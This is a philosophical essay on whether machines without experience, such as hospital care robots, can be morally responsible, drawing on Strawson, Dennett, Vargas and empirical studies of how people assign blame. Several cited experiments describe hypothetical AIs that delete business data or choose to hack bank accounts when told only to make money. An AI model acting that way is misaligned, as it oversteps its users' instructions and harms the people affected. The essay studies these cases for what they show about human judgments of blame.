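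Dennett goes on to ask why anyone would care about being responsible unless we could tie responsibility to "some recognizable social desideratum". Bernáth draws the Revised Responsibility Premise from this, but the premise doesn't follow. We care whether surgeons are competent because competence saves lives, but a surgeon isn't competent just because calling her competent would save lives. Similarly, responsibility may matter to us only because it is socially useful, but it doesn't follow that an agent is responsible whenever calling it responsible would be useful.

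### Vargas asks about results only once

In *Building Better Beings* (2013), Manuel Vargas appeals to results to explain why we should have a practice of praise and blame at all. He thinks the practice makes people better, over time, at noticing moral considerations and acting on them. Bernáth lists him alongside Smart as someone who thinks a being is responsible if blaming it tends to do good, but that isn't quite Vargas's view.

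For a particular wrongdoer, he asks whether she could notice the considerations that mattered in her situation and govern herself by them. A dying man who will never have another chance to improve can still be to blame for what he did last week, because he had those abilities then.

On this theory, care robots wouldn't become responsible just because blaming them did good. They would also have to be able to recognise that a patient's reliance on a promise matters, and to act on it. Semler and Véliz disagree about whether they could do that without experience. So Vargas's theory can't support the Revised Responsibility Premise as Bernáth words it, and anyone who relies on the theory still has to answer the objection from moral reasons.

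Vargas has a reason to keep the capacities in the rules of the practice, though a defender might suggest changing the rules to include robots if blaming them did enough good. Parents often scold a two-year-old as if she already understood what she had done, because this helps her come to understand. The scolding may well do good overall, but she is not yet responsible. The Revised Responsibility Premise therefore has a problem even if nobody ever builds a robot, because it would make two-year-olds responsible as soon as treating them as responsible was good for them.

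### An invented example

Suppose that a country's hospitals use care robots on night rounds, and that families and hospitals start holding the robots responsible for skipped checks. The robots take the complaints into account, which prevents 12 harms a year. But the manufacturers notice that people now complain about the robots instead of the manufacturers, so they test new models less carefully. This adds 20 harms a year. Holding the robots responsible has therefore led to eight more harms a year, so if results decide whether the robots are responsible, they aren't.

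(Strictly speaking, the Revised Responsibility Premise doesn't give us this verdict, because it only makes good results *sufficient* for responsibility. But someone who thinks the robots might be responsible anyway has to say what else could make them so, and the Extension Argument doesn't.)

Parliament then passes a strict liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for every harm their robots cause, whether or not anyone was careless. Asaro (2016) explains in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* that the law treats keepers of wild animals the same way, so if your tiger escapes and bites someone, you pay. Under the new law the manufacturers go back to testing properly, and their remaining carelessness adds only five harms a year. Holding the robots responsible still prevents 12, so the practice now reduces harms by seven a year overall. According to the premise, care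 robots are now morally responsible.

Neither the robots nor anything they did has changed. Suppose the patient broke her wrist in March and the law came into force in September. An expert in the results theory would tell the patient's daughter in April that the robot isn't to blame for the fall, and in October that it is. The expert would change the answer without any new evidence about the fall, because manufacturers now have to pay compensation.

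A defender can reply that many things change their status without changing in themselves. A banknote, for example, stops being legal tender when the central bank withdraws it. If responsibility is something we ascribe, as Hage thinks, perhaps it works the same way. But responsibility, unlike legal tender status, bears on whether resentment is justified. The daughter wants to know whether to resent the robot for what it did to her mother, and it's hard to see how the manufacturers' finances could affect the answer.

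### Looking forwards and looking back

The example shows why Bernáth doubts that being responsible is the same as being useful to blame. In everyday life, he says, we decide whether someone is responsible for something by looking at the facts at or before the time it happened, not at what will happen if we blame them.

The usual reply, which John Rawls made about punishment in 1955, is that different people answer these questions. A legislator chooses laws for their likely effects, while a judge considers what the defendant did. In the same way, we might choose rules for blaming people for the good the rules do, and then apply them by considering only what a person has done.

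This is a good reply, and Vargas's theory has roughly this structure, but it doesn't help the Revised Responsibility Premise. If the judge is to look back, the rules must specify what she should look for, such as whether the robot knew that the patient was relying on it. The robot is then responsible because of what it knew and did, and good results only explain why we have the rules.

Philosophers also describe this problem by saying that usefulness is the wrong kind of reason for blame. Suppose a rich donor will pay for a new ward if the daughter manages to resent the hospital kettle. The offer gives her an excellent reason to try, but no reason to think that the kettle has wronged anyone. In 1962, P. F. Strawson similarly objected to philosophers who defended blame by its effects, saying that this was "not even the right sort of basis" for the practice as we understand it.

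The care robot is a better candidate than the kettle because blaming it works through what it takes in and does next. The premise doesn't mention this feature of the robot, and it allows any sort of benefit and any type of being. Allowing any type causes a further problem, because everything belongs to many types. Even if shouting at kettles does no good in general, some kettles belong to the type "kettles whose owners feel much better after shouting at them". Holding kettles of that type responsible might have good results overall, and the premise would then make them responsible. A defender could allow only natural types, or types of agent, but she would then have to say what makes a thing an agent of the right type. Her answer, rather than the results of holding things responsible, would then determine which things are responsible.

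She could also accept all this and say that we should change what we mean by "responsible". Hage rejects desert, and if he is right, there may be no better reason to blame someone than that blaming them does good. I think this is the most consistent position open to the argument's defenders, but it makes their conclusion less surprising. "The robot could be responsible" would mean only that treating the robot as responsible could be worthwhile, which even someone who thinks the robot can't deserve blame could accept.

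### What blame adds to a repair

The 12 harms in the example are the difference between blaming the robots and doing nothing, but a hospital would be unlikely to do nothing if its robots skipped checks. It could have engineers correct the priority the robots give to speed, retrain the robots on cases like this one, or take them off night shifts.

Suppose that a correction would prevent the same 12 harms without anyone blaming a robot. Blaming the robots as well would then only add the five harms from careless manufacturers. The Revised Responsibility Premise requires only that the results be "positive overall", and Bernáth's wording doesn't settle whether that means better than doing nothing or better than the best alternative. The robots are responsible only on the first reading. The second also implies that a robot could stop being responsible because somebody invented a better way to repair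 it.

We can't repair nurses like this, and most of us wouldn't want to. If a manager could adjust a nurse's priorities while she slept, the nurse would have a serious complaint, even if she became better at her job. When we criticize her instead, we leave it to her to see what was wrong and change her mind. This is part of why blame is valuable between people, but it gives us no reason to blame the care robot instead of correcting it unless the robot is also owed that kind of respect, and those who think it is an agent but not a moral patient can't say that it is.

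Blame might still have a use where engineers can't make precise corrections. A machine that has learned its behaviour from examples may have no single setting for how much speed matters. Telling it why it was wrong to skip the check might work better than changing its software, particularly if the machine also applied the lesson to a promised dose of medicine. But the improvement would come from the explanation. The hostility and wish for remorse that Bernáth includes in blame add nothing for a robot that feels neither.

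It also isn't clear whom the daughter would be blaming. Asaro points out that if programs became legal persons, courts would have to decide whether each running copy was a separate person or all the copies were one. A correction can go to every robot of the same model overnight. If she blames the robot that skipped the check, the identical one on the next ward either shares the blame for something it had no part in or escapes it although it would have done exactly the same. (Human twins raise no such problem, because they don't share a mind that someone can update.)

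Blaming the robot may still help people. Families may feel better when they have someone to blame, and publicly condemning the robot may remind everyone that patients matter more than timetables. Condemning the hospital could do both, as long as the hospital is at fault.

### The responsibility gap

Sometimes no one at the hospital seems to be at fault. Bernáth has the impression that many people who like the idea of responsible machines don't expect blame to improve the machines, but worry that if the machines aren't responsible for the harm they do, nobody will be.

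Andreas Matthias called this the responsibility gap in 2004. Porter (2021) explains in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* that we generally hold people responsible only for what they could control and knew enough about. With an autonomous machine, there may be nobody who had enough control over what it did, or enough awareness of how it worked, to be fairly held responsible for the result. Sparrow makes a similar argument about the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers, but he concludes that it would be wrong to send such weapons to war, not that we should blame the aircraft.

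Wanting to blame someone is not evidence that anyone is to blame. After an earthquake, people may badly want a culprit even though there may not be one. The gap could at most support the Possibility Premise, by adding another benefit of blaming machines.

It may also be smaller than it looks. Porter describes a care home where robots help residents stand up. The robots adapt to each person, and experts have helped make sure they are safe. One day a resident says what he wants in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists. She argues that we can trace responsibility for the injuries to the people who delegated the task to the robot, including those who used it in the home and those who designed and approved it, even though none of them foresaw what it would do.

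She treats blame as a further question. On her view, these people are to blame if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their risk assessment, or if the robot's purpose didn't justify the risk. If they did everything right, the injury is still attributable to them, but nobody is to blame. This leaves something of a gap, though perhaps a harmless one, since we already accept that nobody is to blame when someone falls on a well-lit, well-kept staircase.

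The skipped check is easier to trace than Tom's injury. Somebody gave the robot its priorities, or trained it without finding out what they were, and somebody let it make promises to patients. In *Computer systems*, Johnson argues that when people act by means of a computer, we should morally evaluate the designer, the machine and the user. She says future computers will still be products of human decisions, however independently they behave. She doesn't think this makes the machine a moral agent.

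Someone senior could also agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does, as Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed for weapons. The daughter would then have someone to complain to. But agreeing to take the blame for something isn't the same as having done wrong, so this seems better at filling a gap in accountability than a gap in fault.

None of these replies shows that the robot isn't responsible. Porter herself thinks future machines that genuinely cared about others' interests might share a little responsibility with the people who delegated to them. Responsibility also doesn't have to come in a fixed amount. If a nurse skips a check because her manager told her to hurry, both can be fully to blame. So in theory we could blame a robot without excusing anyone, though psychologists would have to study whether people would manage this in practice.

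### Does blaming the machine excuse the people behind it?

Some evidence suggests that people who put more blame on an AI put less on the company behind it. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, gave 180 people scenarios based on real incidents, such as software that labelled photos of Black people as gorillas, and asked them to divide responsibility between four parties. On average the AI got about 8 per cent, the programmers 40, the company 35 and the government 17. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of how much of a mind people saw in the AI, its share rose by about four percentage points and the company's fell by about three. The shares of the programmers and the government didn't fall significantly.

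The shares had to add up to 100 per cent, so a larger share for the AI had to mean a smaller one for somebody else. The study found that the company got the smaller share. Mello and colleagues found a stronger link when 430 people rated who was responsible for the actions of an AI home assistant. Those who held the assistant more responsible tended to hold the company that made it less responsible, with a correlation of −0.68. Neither result shows that blaming the AI caused people to blame the company less. People who already thought the company had done little wrong might have looked elsewhere for someone to blame.

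Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied how people who have blamed an AI divide the fault when they are no longer allowed to blame it. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, from a set that included a leaked manuscript and an AI that deleted business data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

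About 36 per cent of jurors had given the AI some fault in at least one case. If they had been blaming it as a stand-in for the company, its share should have gone to the company when the AI was removed. But in 71 of the 97 verdicts that blamed the AI, some of that share went to the victim or the user. One juror had given 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Without the AI, the company's share fell to 30 per cent, while the victim's rose to 25 and the user's to 45.

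The figure of 71 is high because it includes jurors who only scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. Without them it falls to 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27 per cent. Still, at least one of these jurors distinguished the AI from the company, giving the AI 65 per cent of the fault for the deleted data and explaining that the company hadn't been directly involved in deleting it.

Other experiments let people blame everyone as much as they like. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described an AI that stole money by hacking bank accounts, and had about 160 people rate the blame of the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, his average blame was 86.7 and the AI's was 47.4. When he had only told it to make money and it chose the method itself, his blame fell to 49.7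 and the AI's rose to 73.7. The user had also done much less wrong in the second version, and people should blame him less for that whatever they think of the AI. His lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that blame shifted from him to the AI.

A later experiment included a developer who had either ignored security test results or never run the tests. Participants blamed the AI more when it had chosen the method itself, but their blame of the developer didn't change significantly, so here, at least, blaming the machine didn't protect the company that made it. Adding the developer lowered participants' ratings of the user and made little difference to their ratings of the AI.

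There is also evidence of the opposite effect. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with between 296 and 602 participants each. They described a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, but left it unclear which member was at fault. Participants held the human employee 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. This happened even when they imagined being the employee. The researchers attribute the effect to people seeing an AI as having less freedom to act than a human colleague. They hadn't registered their plans in advance, but they found the effect in all four studies.

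These findings are compatible, because an AI may take some blame away from the people around it but less than a human colleague would. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blaming one party reduced blame of the other whether the first was a person or a machine. If so, the danger of scapegoating is not new, and a hospital that can't blame its robots may try to blame its nurses instead.

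All of these studies measure what people say about imagined cases, but the 20 extra harms in the invented example come from what manufacturers do. A company may care more about its legal bills than about how strangers divide the blame. The experiments make it plausible that manufacturers would be careless, but they don't show how careless, or whether a law would prevent it.

### Could anyone find out?

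This uncertainty is a small part of a much larger one. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in southern Germany, about a century before the birth of Christ, who spares a pregnant woman's life. Sparing her seems obviously good, but one of her remote descendants is Adolf Hitler. Lenman argues that much of what we do affects who will be born, and that the consequences spread for as long as there are people. We can foresee only a tiny part of them, so if the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, we hardly ever know which act is right.

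Bernáth uses this to argue against the Possibility Premise. Holding machines responsible would greatly change morality, and nobody could test its effects on everyday life in a laboratory. Philosophers still disagree about whether holding *people* responsible does more good than harm, even though we have done it for thousands of years. He thinks the question about machines needs evidence about whole societies, and that until someone gathers it, we can't tell whether it would be good enough. He therefore thinks we should be agnostic about whether blaming machines could ever turn out to do good.

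Consequentialists often reply that their theory is an account of what makes an act right, not a method for deciding what to do. Bernáth dismisses this as irrelevant because defenders of the Extension Argument want to revise our practices in light of the results. That is fair against someone proposing a reform. But the argument concludes only that unconscious machines might be responsible, and to support that conclusion, its defenders need a claim about what *makes* a being responsible.

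They can also say that we should go by the consequences we can reasonably foresee. A health service could hold robots responsible in some hospitals and not in others, then count the falls and check how carefully the manufacturers were testing. Lenman would point out that this leaves out nearly all the consequences, but the same is true of seat belts and vaccines. If ignorance of the distant future means we can't tell whether blaming robots does good, we can't tell whether anything does. Bernáth makes the better point that a change in our moral attitudes is harder to test than a vaccine, because its effects may take generations to appear and can't be confined to one hospital.

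Even this makes it difficult, but not impossible in principle, to find out whether blaming robots does good. Elsewhere, Bernáth counts a wrongdoer as blameworthy in principle even if nobody ever discovers her secret. By the same standard, blaming robots could in principle turn out to do good, because someone with the right knowledge of its effects could see that it did.

His objection also depends on reading the premise as a claim about what we could discover. A weaker premise is enough if the conclusion is only that robots could be responsible, whether or not anyone ever knew it. In the invented example, seven fewer patients are harmed each year even if nobody keeps count.

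But giving up the claim about discovery weakens a different premise. Dennett argues for a results-based kind of responsibility on the grounds that we have no reason to care about any other kind, and he requires the social benefit to be *recognizable*. If nobody could ever recognise the benefits of blaming robots, we would have no more reason to care about this kind of responsibility than about the metaphysical kind he wants to replace. The daughter, who can't answer the original question about the robot, would instead face a question about the whole future of society, which she can't answer either.

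## Could a common practice of blaming machines make them responsible?

Smart and Dennett justify blame by its effects. P. F. Strawson agreed that blame often works, but he thought this defence missed most of what blame is. *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson 1962) starts from how much we care about other people's feelings and intentions towards us. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way you wouldn't resent the accident.

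Strawson hoped to settle a dispute about determinism, roughly the view that earlier events fix everything anyone does. Pessimists, as he called them, thought that nobody could deserve blame if determinism were true. Optimists replied that blame would still be a good way of regulating behaviour. Strawson agreed with the pessimists that this reply was inadequate, but he denied that only a special kind of freedom could supply what was missing. He thought the optimists had left out the reactive attitudes.

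He described three kinds. We resent what people do to us, we are indignant about what they do to others, and we feel guilty or obliged because of what others can demand of us. In his terms, the patient who broke her wrist might resent the care robot and her daughter might be indignant on her behalf, but the robot can't feel guilty.

### Quarrelling with a robot and managing it

Suppose a nurse misses a check because she didn't know about the promise, or because someone sent her to an emergency. Strawson points out that pleas like these excuse what she did without suggesting that she is the wrong sort of person to resent. Someone who pleads "He's only a child" is instead asking us to stop seeing him as a person to resent at all, at least for now, and to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude.

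To take this attitude to someone is to see them as something to manage, cure or train. It can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. You can fight or negotiate with such a person, but you can't quarrel or reason with them. The ward manager who takes an unreliable robot off night shifts has this attitude to it. "It's only a robot" seems to be the same sort of plea as "he's only a child", though a child will outgrow the excuse.

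We can take the objective attitude to ordinary adults too, as a rest from the strain of dealing with them or out of curiosity, but Strawson thinks we can't keep it up for long. With machines, we keep it up easily. Most people manage their cars for years without any strain, and get angry at them only briefly, such as when one won't start.

Strawson says we also tend to take the objective attitude to anyone "wholly impervious to the self-reactive attitudes", such as guilt and a sense of obligation. This seems to count against the care robot. But he adds that people who accept a penalty as their due don't always feel pangs of remorse, and that their readiness to accept it belongs on the same continuum as these feelings. The robot is ready to admit its fault and make amends. Strawson doesn't discuss whether such readiness would count in a being that never had any of these feelings.

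He also doubts that anyone could fully develop one or two of these kinds of attitude without a trace of the rest. Such a being, he says, would be either a moral idiot or a saint. A robot that accepted everyone's claims on it and made none of its own would be rather like the saint, and we hold saints responsible for what they do.

A harder problem is that indignation involves withdrawing some goodwill. For Strawson, this includes relaxing our usual demand that other people be spared suffering if possible. We can still see the wrongdoer as one of us, but we are readier to let him suffer for what he did. If nothing can be good or bad for the care robot, we never had that kind of goodwill towards it, so we can't withdraw any.

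### Does holding someone responsible make them responsible?

According to Strawson, the general framework of these attitudes comes with human society and "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification". He compares it to induction, the habit of expecting the future to resemble the past. We can improve how we reason from experience, but we didn't choose to reason that way and we couldn't stop. So Strawson would say that anyone who asks what deep fact about nurses justifies our ever blaming them misunderstands what blame is.

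Philosophers have developed this idea in two ways. Some think people are responsible because their community holds them responsible, much as a word means what it does because people use it that way. We can call this the constitutive reading. Others, on the fairness reading, think the practice of holding people responsible has its own standards, which a whole community can fail to meet.

R. Jay Wallace developed the fairness reading in 1994. He agrees that to hold people responsible is to be prone to resentment, indignation and guilt. But according to a 1995 review of *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments*, he thinks these reactions are justified only if they are fair, and fair only towards those who can grasp moral reasons and control their conduct accordingly. On this view, widespread resentment wouldn't make a robot responsible if it lacked these abilities, though a robot that had them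 might be responsible even if everyone dismissed the idea.

Much in Strawson's text supports the fairness reading. The pleas he describes cover when we should withhold resentment, as well as when we do. He also says there is "endless room" for criticism and justification inside the framework. In *P. F. Strawson, Moral Theories and ‘The Problem of Blame’*, Alvarez argues that later writers have misinterpreted parts of the lecture and disputes that Strawson made responsibility depend on our responses.

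The constitutive reading also has trouble with some historical cases. In 1386, a court at Falaise in Normandy had a sow executed for killing a child. If the townspeople sincerely blamed the sow, and did so as a settled practice, the reading implies that the sow was responsible. A defender could reply that they were only putting on a show of justice, or that one town's habits aren't the practice of a moral community. But even if all of medieval Europe had sincerely blamed pigs, it seems more natural to say that everyone was mistaken than that the pigs were responsible.

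The constitutive reading has the opposite problem when a community refuses to blame some people. Slaveholders might treat their slaves purely as livestock, to be trained and managed but never resented or thanked. The constitutive reading then implies that the slaves are not responsible for what they do. On the fairness reading, the slaves are responsible, and the slaveholders wrong them partly by failing to recognise this.

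Strawson's remarks on childhood support the constitutive reading less than they may seem to. He says that parents can't take either attitude to a young child in a pure form, and that their blame starts as a sort of rehearsal and gradually becomes the real thing. But as with the two-year-old whose parents scold her, blame helps make the child responsible only by developing her abilities. It could do the same for a robot only if the robot could learn from it.

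### The argument Bernáth recommends

Bernáth thinks the Extension Argument has so many problems that its defenders should try a different one, which he credits to an anonymous reviewer. It goes roughly like this:

1. The moral practice of a community determines which types of being are morally responsible, whatever those beings are like in themselves.
2. A community could spontaneously come to blame unconscious machines.

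Therefore unconscious machines could be morally responsible.

This argument avoids most of the Extension Argument's problems. It doesn't depend on whether experience affects behaviour, so it doesn't need causal closure or Libet's experiments. It also doesn't require working out whether blaming robots does more good than harm. But it depends entirely on its first step, the strongest form of the constitutive reading, which anyone who prefers Wallace's view will reject.

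Bernáth calls this a Strawsonian strategy, but it goes further than Strawson does. Strawson says that particular cases within the framework are open to review, though the framework as a whole isn't. Blaming machines would extend the framework to a new kind of being, and it is natural to treat that extension as one of the cases we can review. We could then ask whether "it's only a robot" is a good plea, just as we ask whether "he's only a child" is a good plea for a boy of fifteen. If it is, people who blame robots are mistaken, even if everyone does it.

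Bernáth has two reservations of his own. One is that the argument could defend people who had already come to blame machines, but it gives nobody a reason to start. The conclusion is only about what is possible, so this reservation doesn't undermine it, but it does make the argument of little use to the patient's daughter. If her community doesn't blame robots, the robot isn't responsible, and she can't make it responsible by being the first to resent it.

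If a common practice of blaming machines made them responsible, their responsibility could also vary from place to place. Suppose people in one country come to blame care robots and people in a neighbouring country don't. If two robots of the same model, one in each country, skip the same check on the same night, only one of them is responsible. We accept this kind of variation in table manners, because good table manners depend only on what the people around you expect. But the daughter thinks that whether the robot wronged her mother depends on more than what people expect.

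The word "spontaneously" matters too. Suppose a manufacturer notices that families complain less to the company when a robot apologises in a sad voice, so it gives all its robots sad voices. The families' resentment of the robots is natural, but the manufacturer arranged it for its own benefit. If this counts as spontaneous, a company can make its products responsible by designing them to attract resentment. If it doesn't, the defender has to say which influences on a practice are acceptable, using standards from outside the practice.

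Strawson's remarks about choice raise a further difficulty. He thinks it is useless to ask whether we should give up blaming each other, because we can't. But he adds that if we could choose, it would be rational to decide by weighing the gains and losses to human life. *Moral Sense and the Foundations of Responsibility* (2011) distinguishes naturalist, pragmatic and rationalist strands in his argument. The naturalist strand protects blame between people, but it doesn't protect blaming machines. Most of us can easily avoid that, so we do have a choice about it, at least for now. A follower of Strawson who wonders whether to start blaming machines therefore has to weigh gains and losses, as the Consequentialist Responsibility Premise also requires.

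### Virtual responsibility and pragmatic personhood

Coeckelbergh comes closest to the position Bernáth sketches. In *Virtual Moral Agency, Virtual Moral Responsibility* (2009), he focuses on how machines appear to us rather than on what goes on inside them. We can't look into other people's minds either, and we respond to them as agents because of how they look and behave. He thinks we can ascribe virtual agency and virtual responsibility to a robot if it appears to us as an agent in the same way.

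Bernáth reads Coeckelbergh as giving virtual responsibility the same normative role as ordinary responsibility, without claiming that they are the same thing. But it is hard to see how they differ. If the daughter would be right to resent a virtually responsible robot, then its responsibility seems no different from the ordinary kind. If she would be wrong to resent it, then its responsibility doesn't play the same role.

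Perhaps her anger would be like that of an audience booing a pantomime villain. The audience is reacting to how the character appears and isn't confused, but nobody demands an apology from the actor afterwards. Many people may well treat machines this way, which would also explain why Coeckelbergh stops short of full responsibility. But the robot on the ward isn't playing a part, and the patient's wrist is really broken.

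Madva asks whether we should develop a variant of the reactive attitudes for robots, or an entirely new set. This might suit the daughter better than pretending to be angry. Her attitude to the robot could be more than the annoyance she'd feel at a broken lift, without including a wish for it to feel remorse. But that attitude wouldn't be blame as Bernáth defines it, so it wouldn't show that the robot was responsible in his sense.

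In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer, often to solve practical problems, rather than a hidden fact about machines. A society can confer only part of the bundle. For example, a law might treat an AI system as a party to contracts so that it could be sanctioned for breaking one. They think a society could do this without first deciding whether the system was conscious.

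Strawson describes attitudes that people can't help having, while Leibo and his colleagues describe an arrangement that a society could adopt on purpose and later withdraw. That makes their view better suited to reform than the argument Bernáth recommends, but it confers something closer to legal liability than to moral responsibility. Leibo and his colleagues also warn that designers can exploit our social instincts by making machines seem like persons, as the manufacturer with the sad voices does.

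*Artificial Persons* starts from capacities instead of practices. It borrows John Rawls's idea that someone counts as a person, for political purposes, if they have a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. It argues that neither capacity requires sentience, and doubts that any current AI system has either. On this view, a society would be mistaken to refuse recognition to a machine with both capacities or to grant it to a machine with neither. This account concerns political standing more than blame, but it has an advantage over the constitutive reading because it allows for a community to be wrong.

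### Must we think a machine can feel in order to blame it?

Bernáth's other reservation is that taking a moral stance towards something may require regarding it as conscious. He notes that Coeckelbergh stresses the same point. If so, a community that blamed machines would also have to believe the machines had experiences.

This wouldn't show that the machines had experiences. People might blame a robot because they wrongly believed that it could feel. According to the first step of the argument, the practice determines whether the robot is responsible, whatever the robot is like, so even this mistaken practice would make it responsible. The reservation therefore weakens the argument less than Bernáth suggests, unless we add that a practice has to be free of serious factual mistakes. That addition is sensible, but it moves us towards the fairness reading.

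The reservation is more serious if the daughter knows that the care robot has no experiences. If blaming it means regarding it as conscious, she can't blame it without believing something she knows to be false. Madva thinks this sort of blame is close to impossible. He also says that Strawson would probably have denied that a zombie was conceivable, so Strawson may never have thought that something could behave like a person without being conscious.

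Psychologists can help answer whether people can blame something they think has no feelings. In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) came close to observing blame as it happens. Forty students each spent about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which then wrongly told them that they hadn't done well enough in a game to win a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65 per cent held Robovie morally accountable to some degree, though less than they would a person and more than a vending machine. Many also attributed mental or emotional states to Robovie, so their blame is consistent with Bernáth's reservation.

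In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart told 347 people about an AI system that risked poisoning people by using a new fertiliser, and varied how sophisticated the system was. Participants were willing to blame the system, and how much they blamed it depended strongly on whether they thought it knew about the risk. They thought more sophisticated systems were more capable of knowing. But knowing about a risk needn't involve feeling anything, and the results don't show that participants attributed feelings to the system.

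People may say that a robot "knew" something only as a figure of speech, as we say that a thermostat thinks it's cold. Stuart and Kneer tested this in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), with 513 participants who read about a person, a company or a robot that knowingly took a dangerous risk. Participants judged the three fairly similarly. When they could say that the robot "knew" only metaphorically, they mostly didn't. They also blamed the robot less when the risk led to harm than when it didn't, which is odd, since we usually blame people more when harm results. Stuart and Kneer suggest that participants may have been wary of excusing the humans involved.

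Gray, Gray and Wegner compared feeling with thinking more directly in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). More than 2,000 people compared pairs of characters, including a baby, a dog, an adult and a robot. Their answers fell along two dimensions, which the researchers called experience (including pain, fear and hunger) and agency (including memory, planning and self-control). How much people thought a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated strongly with its agency (0.82) and only weakly with its experience (0.22). These figures are rough because there were only 13 characters, but they suggest that people look mainly at a being's agency when they decide whether it deserves punishment.

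Nahmias, Allen and Loveall (2020) found a closer link between feeling and responsibility. In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, they described humanoid robots to people and asked what the robots could feel, how well they could reason, and whether they had free will and were responsible. People who thought a robot could feel emotions were more likely to think it had free will and could be responsible. The researchers suggest that people connect the two because nothing could really matter to an agent without emotions. The finding agrees with Shepherd's study of machines with and without conscious sensations.

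These results may conflict less than they seem to. Gray and her colleagues asked people to compare very different characters, including a baby, who feels a great deal but can't plan anything. Nahmias and his colleagues asked only about humanoid robots. People may think that a being needs agency to be responsible, and consider whether it can feel only when it clearly has agency but might not feel anything. The care robot is such a case, so the studies of humanoid robots are probably the better guide to it.

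The best evidence against the reservation comes from *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021), which reports two studies with 3,559 participants in total. Participants wanted to punish automated agents that did harm, although they didn't attribute mental states to them. They also didn't think that punishment would deter the machines or give them what they deserved.

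If wanting to punish something is enough for blame, these participants blamed machines without regarding them as conscious, and the reservation is false. But people also lash out at machines in frustration. Madva admits that he often has outbursts of something like blame at machines, and he doesn't count these as real blame. The participants' doubts about deterrence and desert suggest that their urge to punish was more like one of these outbursts than a considered judgment that the machine was to blame. We would need to know whether they still wanted to punish the machine after reflection, and none of these studies followed people for long enough to find out.

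A growing practice of blaming machines might also change what people believe about them. In 2024, Colombatto and Fleming reported that about two thirds of 300 Americans were willing to attribute some degree of experience to ChatGPT, and that people who used it more often tended to attribute more. So if families started to blame care robots after years of living with them, many would probably also think the robots had feelings. To find out whether the blame depended on that belief, someone would have to convince the families that the robots feel nothing and then check which people were still angry at them.

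If nobody stayed angry, the families' practice would have depended on a mistake. If many people did, Bernáth's reservation would be wrong. The robots would then be responsible on the constitutive reading, but on the fairness reading the families would still have to show that the robots could understand why it was wrong to leave a patient alone.

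## Do companies show that an agent without experience can be responsible?

Hardly anyone has a settled habit of blaming machines, but people have blamed companies for generations. When a chemical firm poisons a river, the people who live downstream are often angry with the firm as well as its managers, and they may stay angry after those managers have retired. Yet a firm doesn't seem to feel anything. Its finance director may lie awake over the fine, but the firm doesn't. This suggests a short argument:

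1. Some companies are morally responsible for what they do, and not just because the people in them are.
2. A company, as distinct from those people, has no experiences.

Therefore a being can be morally responsible without having experiences.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of the premises. A few philosophers reject the second. Eric Schwitzgebel, for example, argues that if consciousness depends only on how matter is organised, companies are probably conscious. Most people who write about companies find this hard to believe, including many who think companies can be responsible. The first premise is easier to challenge, because blaming a company may just be shorthand for blaming the people who run it.

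### How a group can hold a view that its members reject

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group's views aren't always just the views of its members. They rely partly on results about voting, which an invented example can illustrate. A hospital asks a panel of three people whether it was at fault for a patient's fall. Under the hospital's rules, it was at fault if and only if it had promised to check on her and had enough staff that night to do so.

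| | Did it promise a check? | Did it have enough staff? | Was it at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carl | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the panel would contradict itself if it went with the majority on every question. Most members think that the hospital promised the check, and most think that it had enough staff, which together mean that it was at fault. But most also think that it wasn't at fault. The panel could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the first two questions and working out the third from the results. Its view would then be that the hospital was at fault, which only Ana believes.

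With one more condition, the panel can reach a view that none of its members holds. Suppose the hospital was at fault only if a check would also have prevented the fall. Ben and Carl think it would have, but Ana thinks it wouldn't. Each of them now thinks a different condition fails, so all three think the hospital wasn't at fault. But each condition gets two votes out of three, so the panel finds the hospital at fault.

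The panel's verdict still depends entirely on how its members voted and how it combined their votes. But you can't work out the panel's view on fault just from its members' views on fault. According to List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, when a view like this guides what a group does, holding the individual members responsible may not be plausible.

This doesn't yet show that the panel is an agent. A spreadsheet that combined the three sets of answers would also give a verdict that nobody believed. List argues separately that some groups are agents. Economists explain what firms do by treating each firm as a single agent that pursues profit, and international relations scholars treat states similarly. He thinks that if we can't explain what these groups do without attributing beliefs and goals to them, we should accept, at least provisionally, that they have them.

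He adds that being a *moral* agent takes more. He and Pettit set three conditions for responsibility: the agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes. Experience is not one of the conditions.

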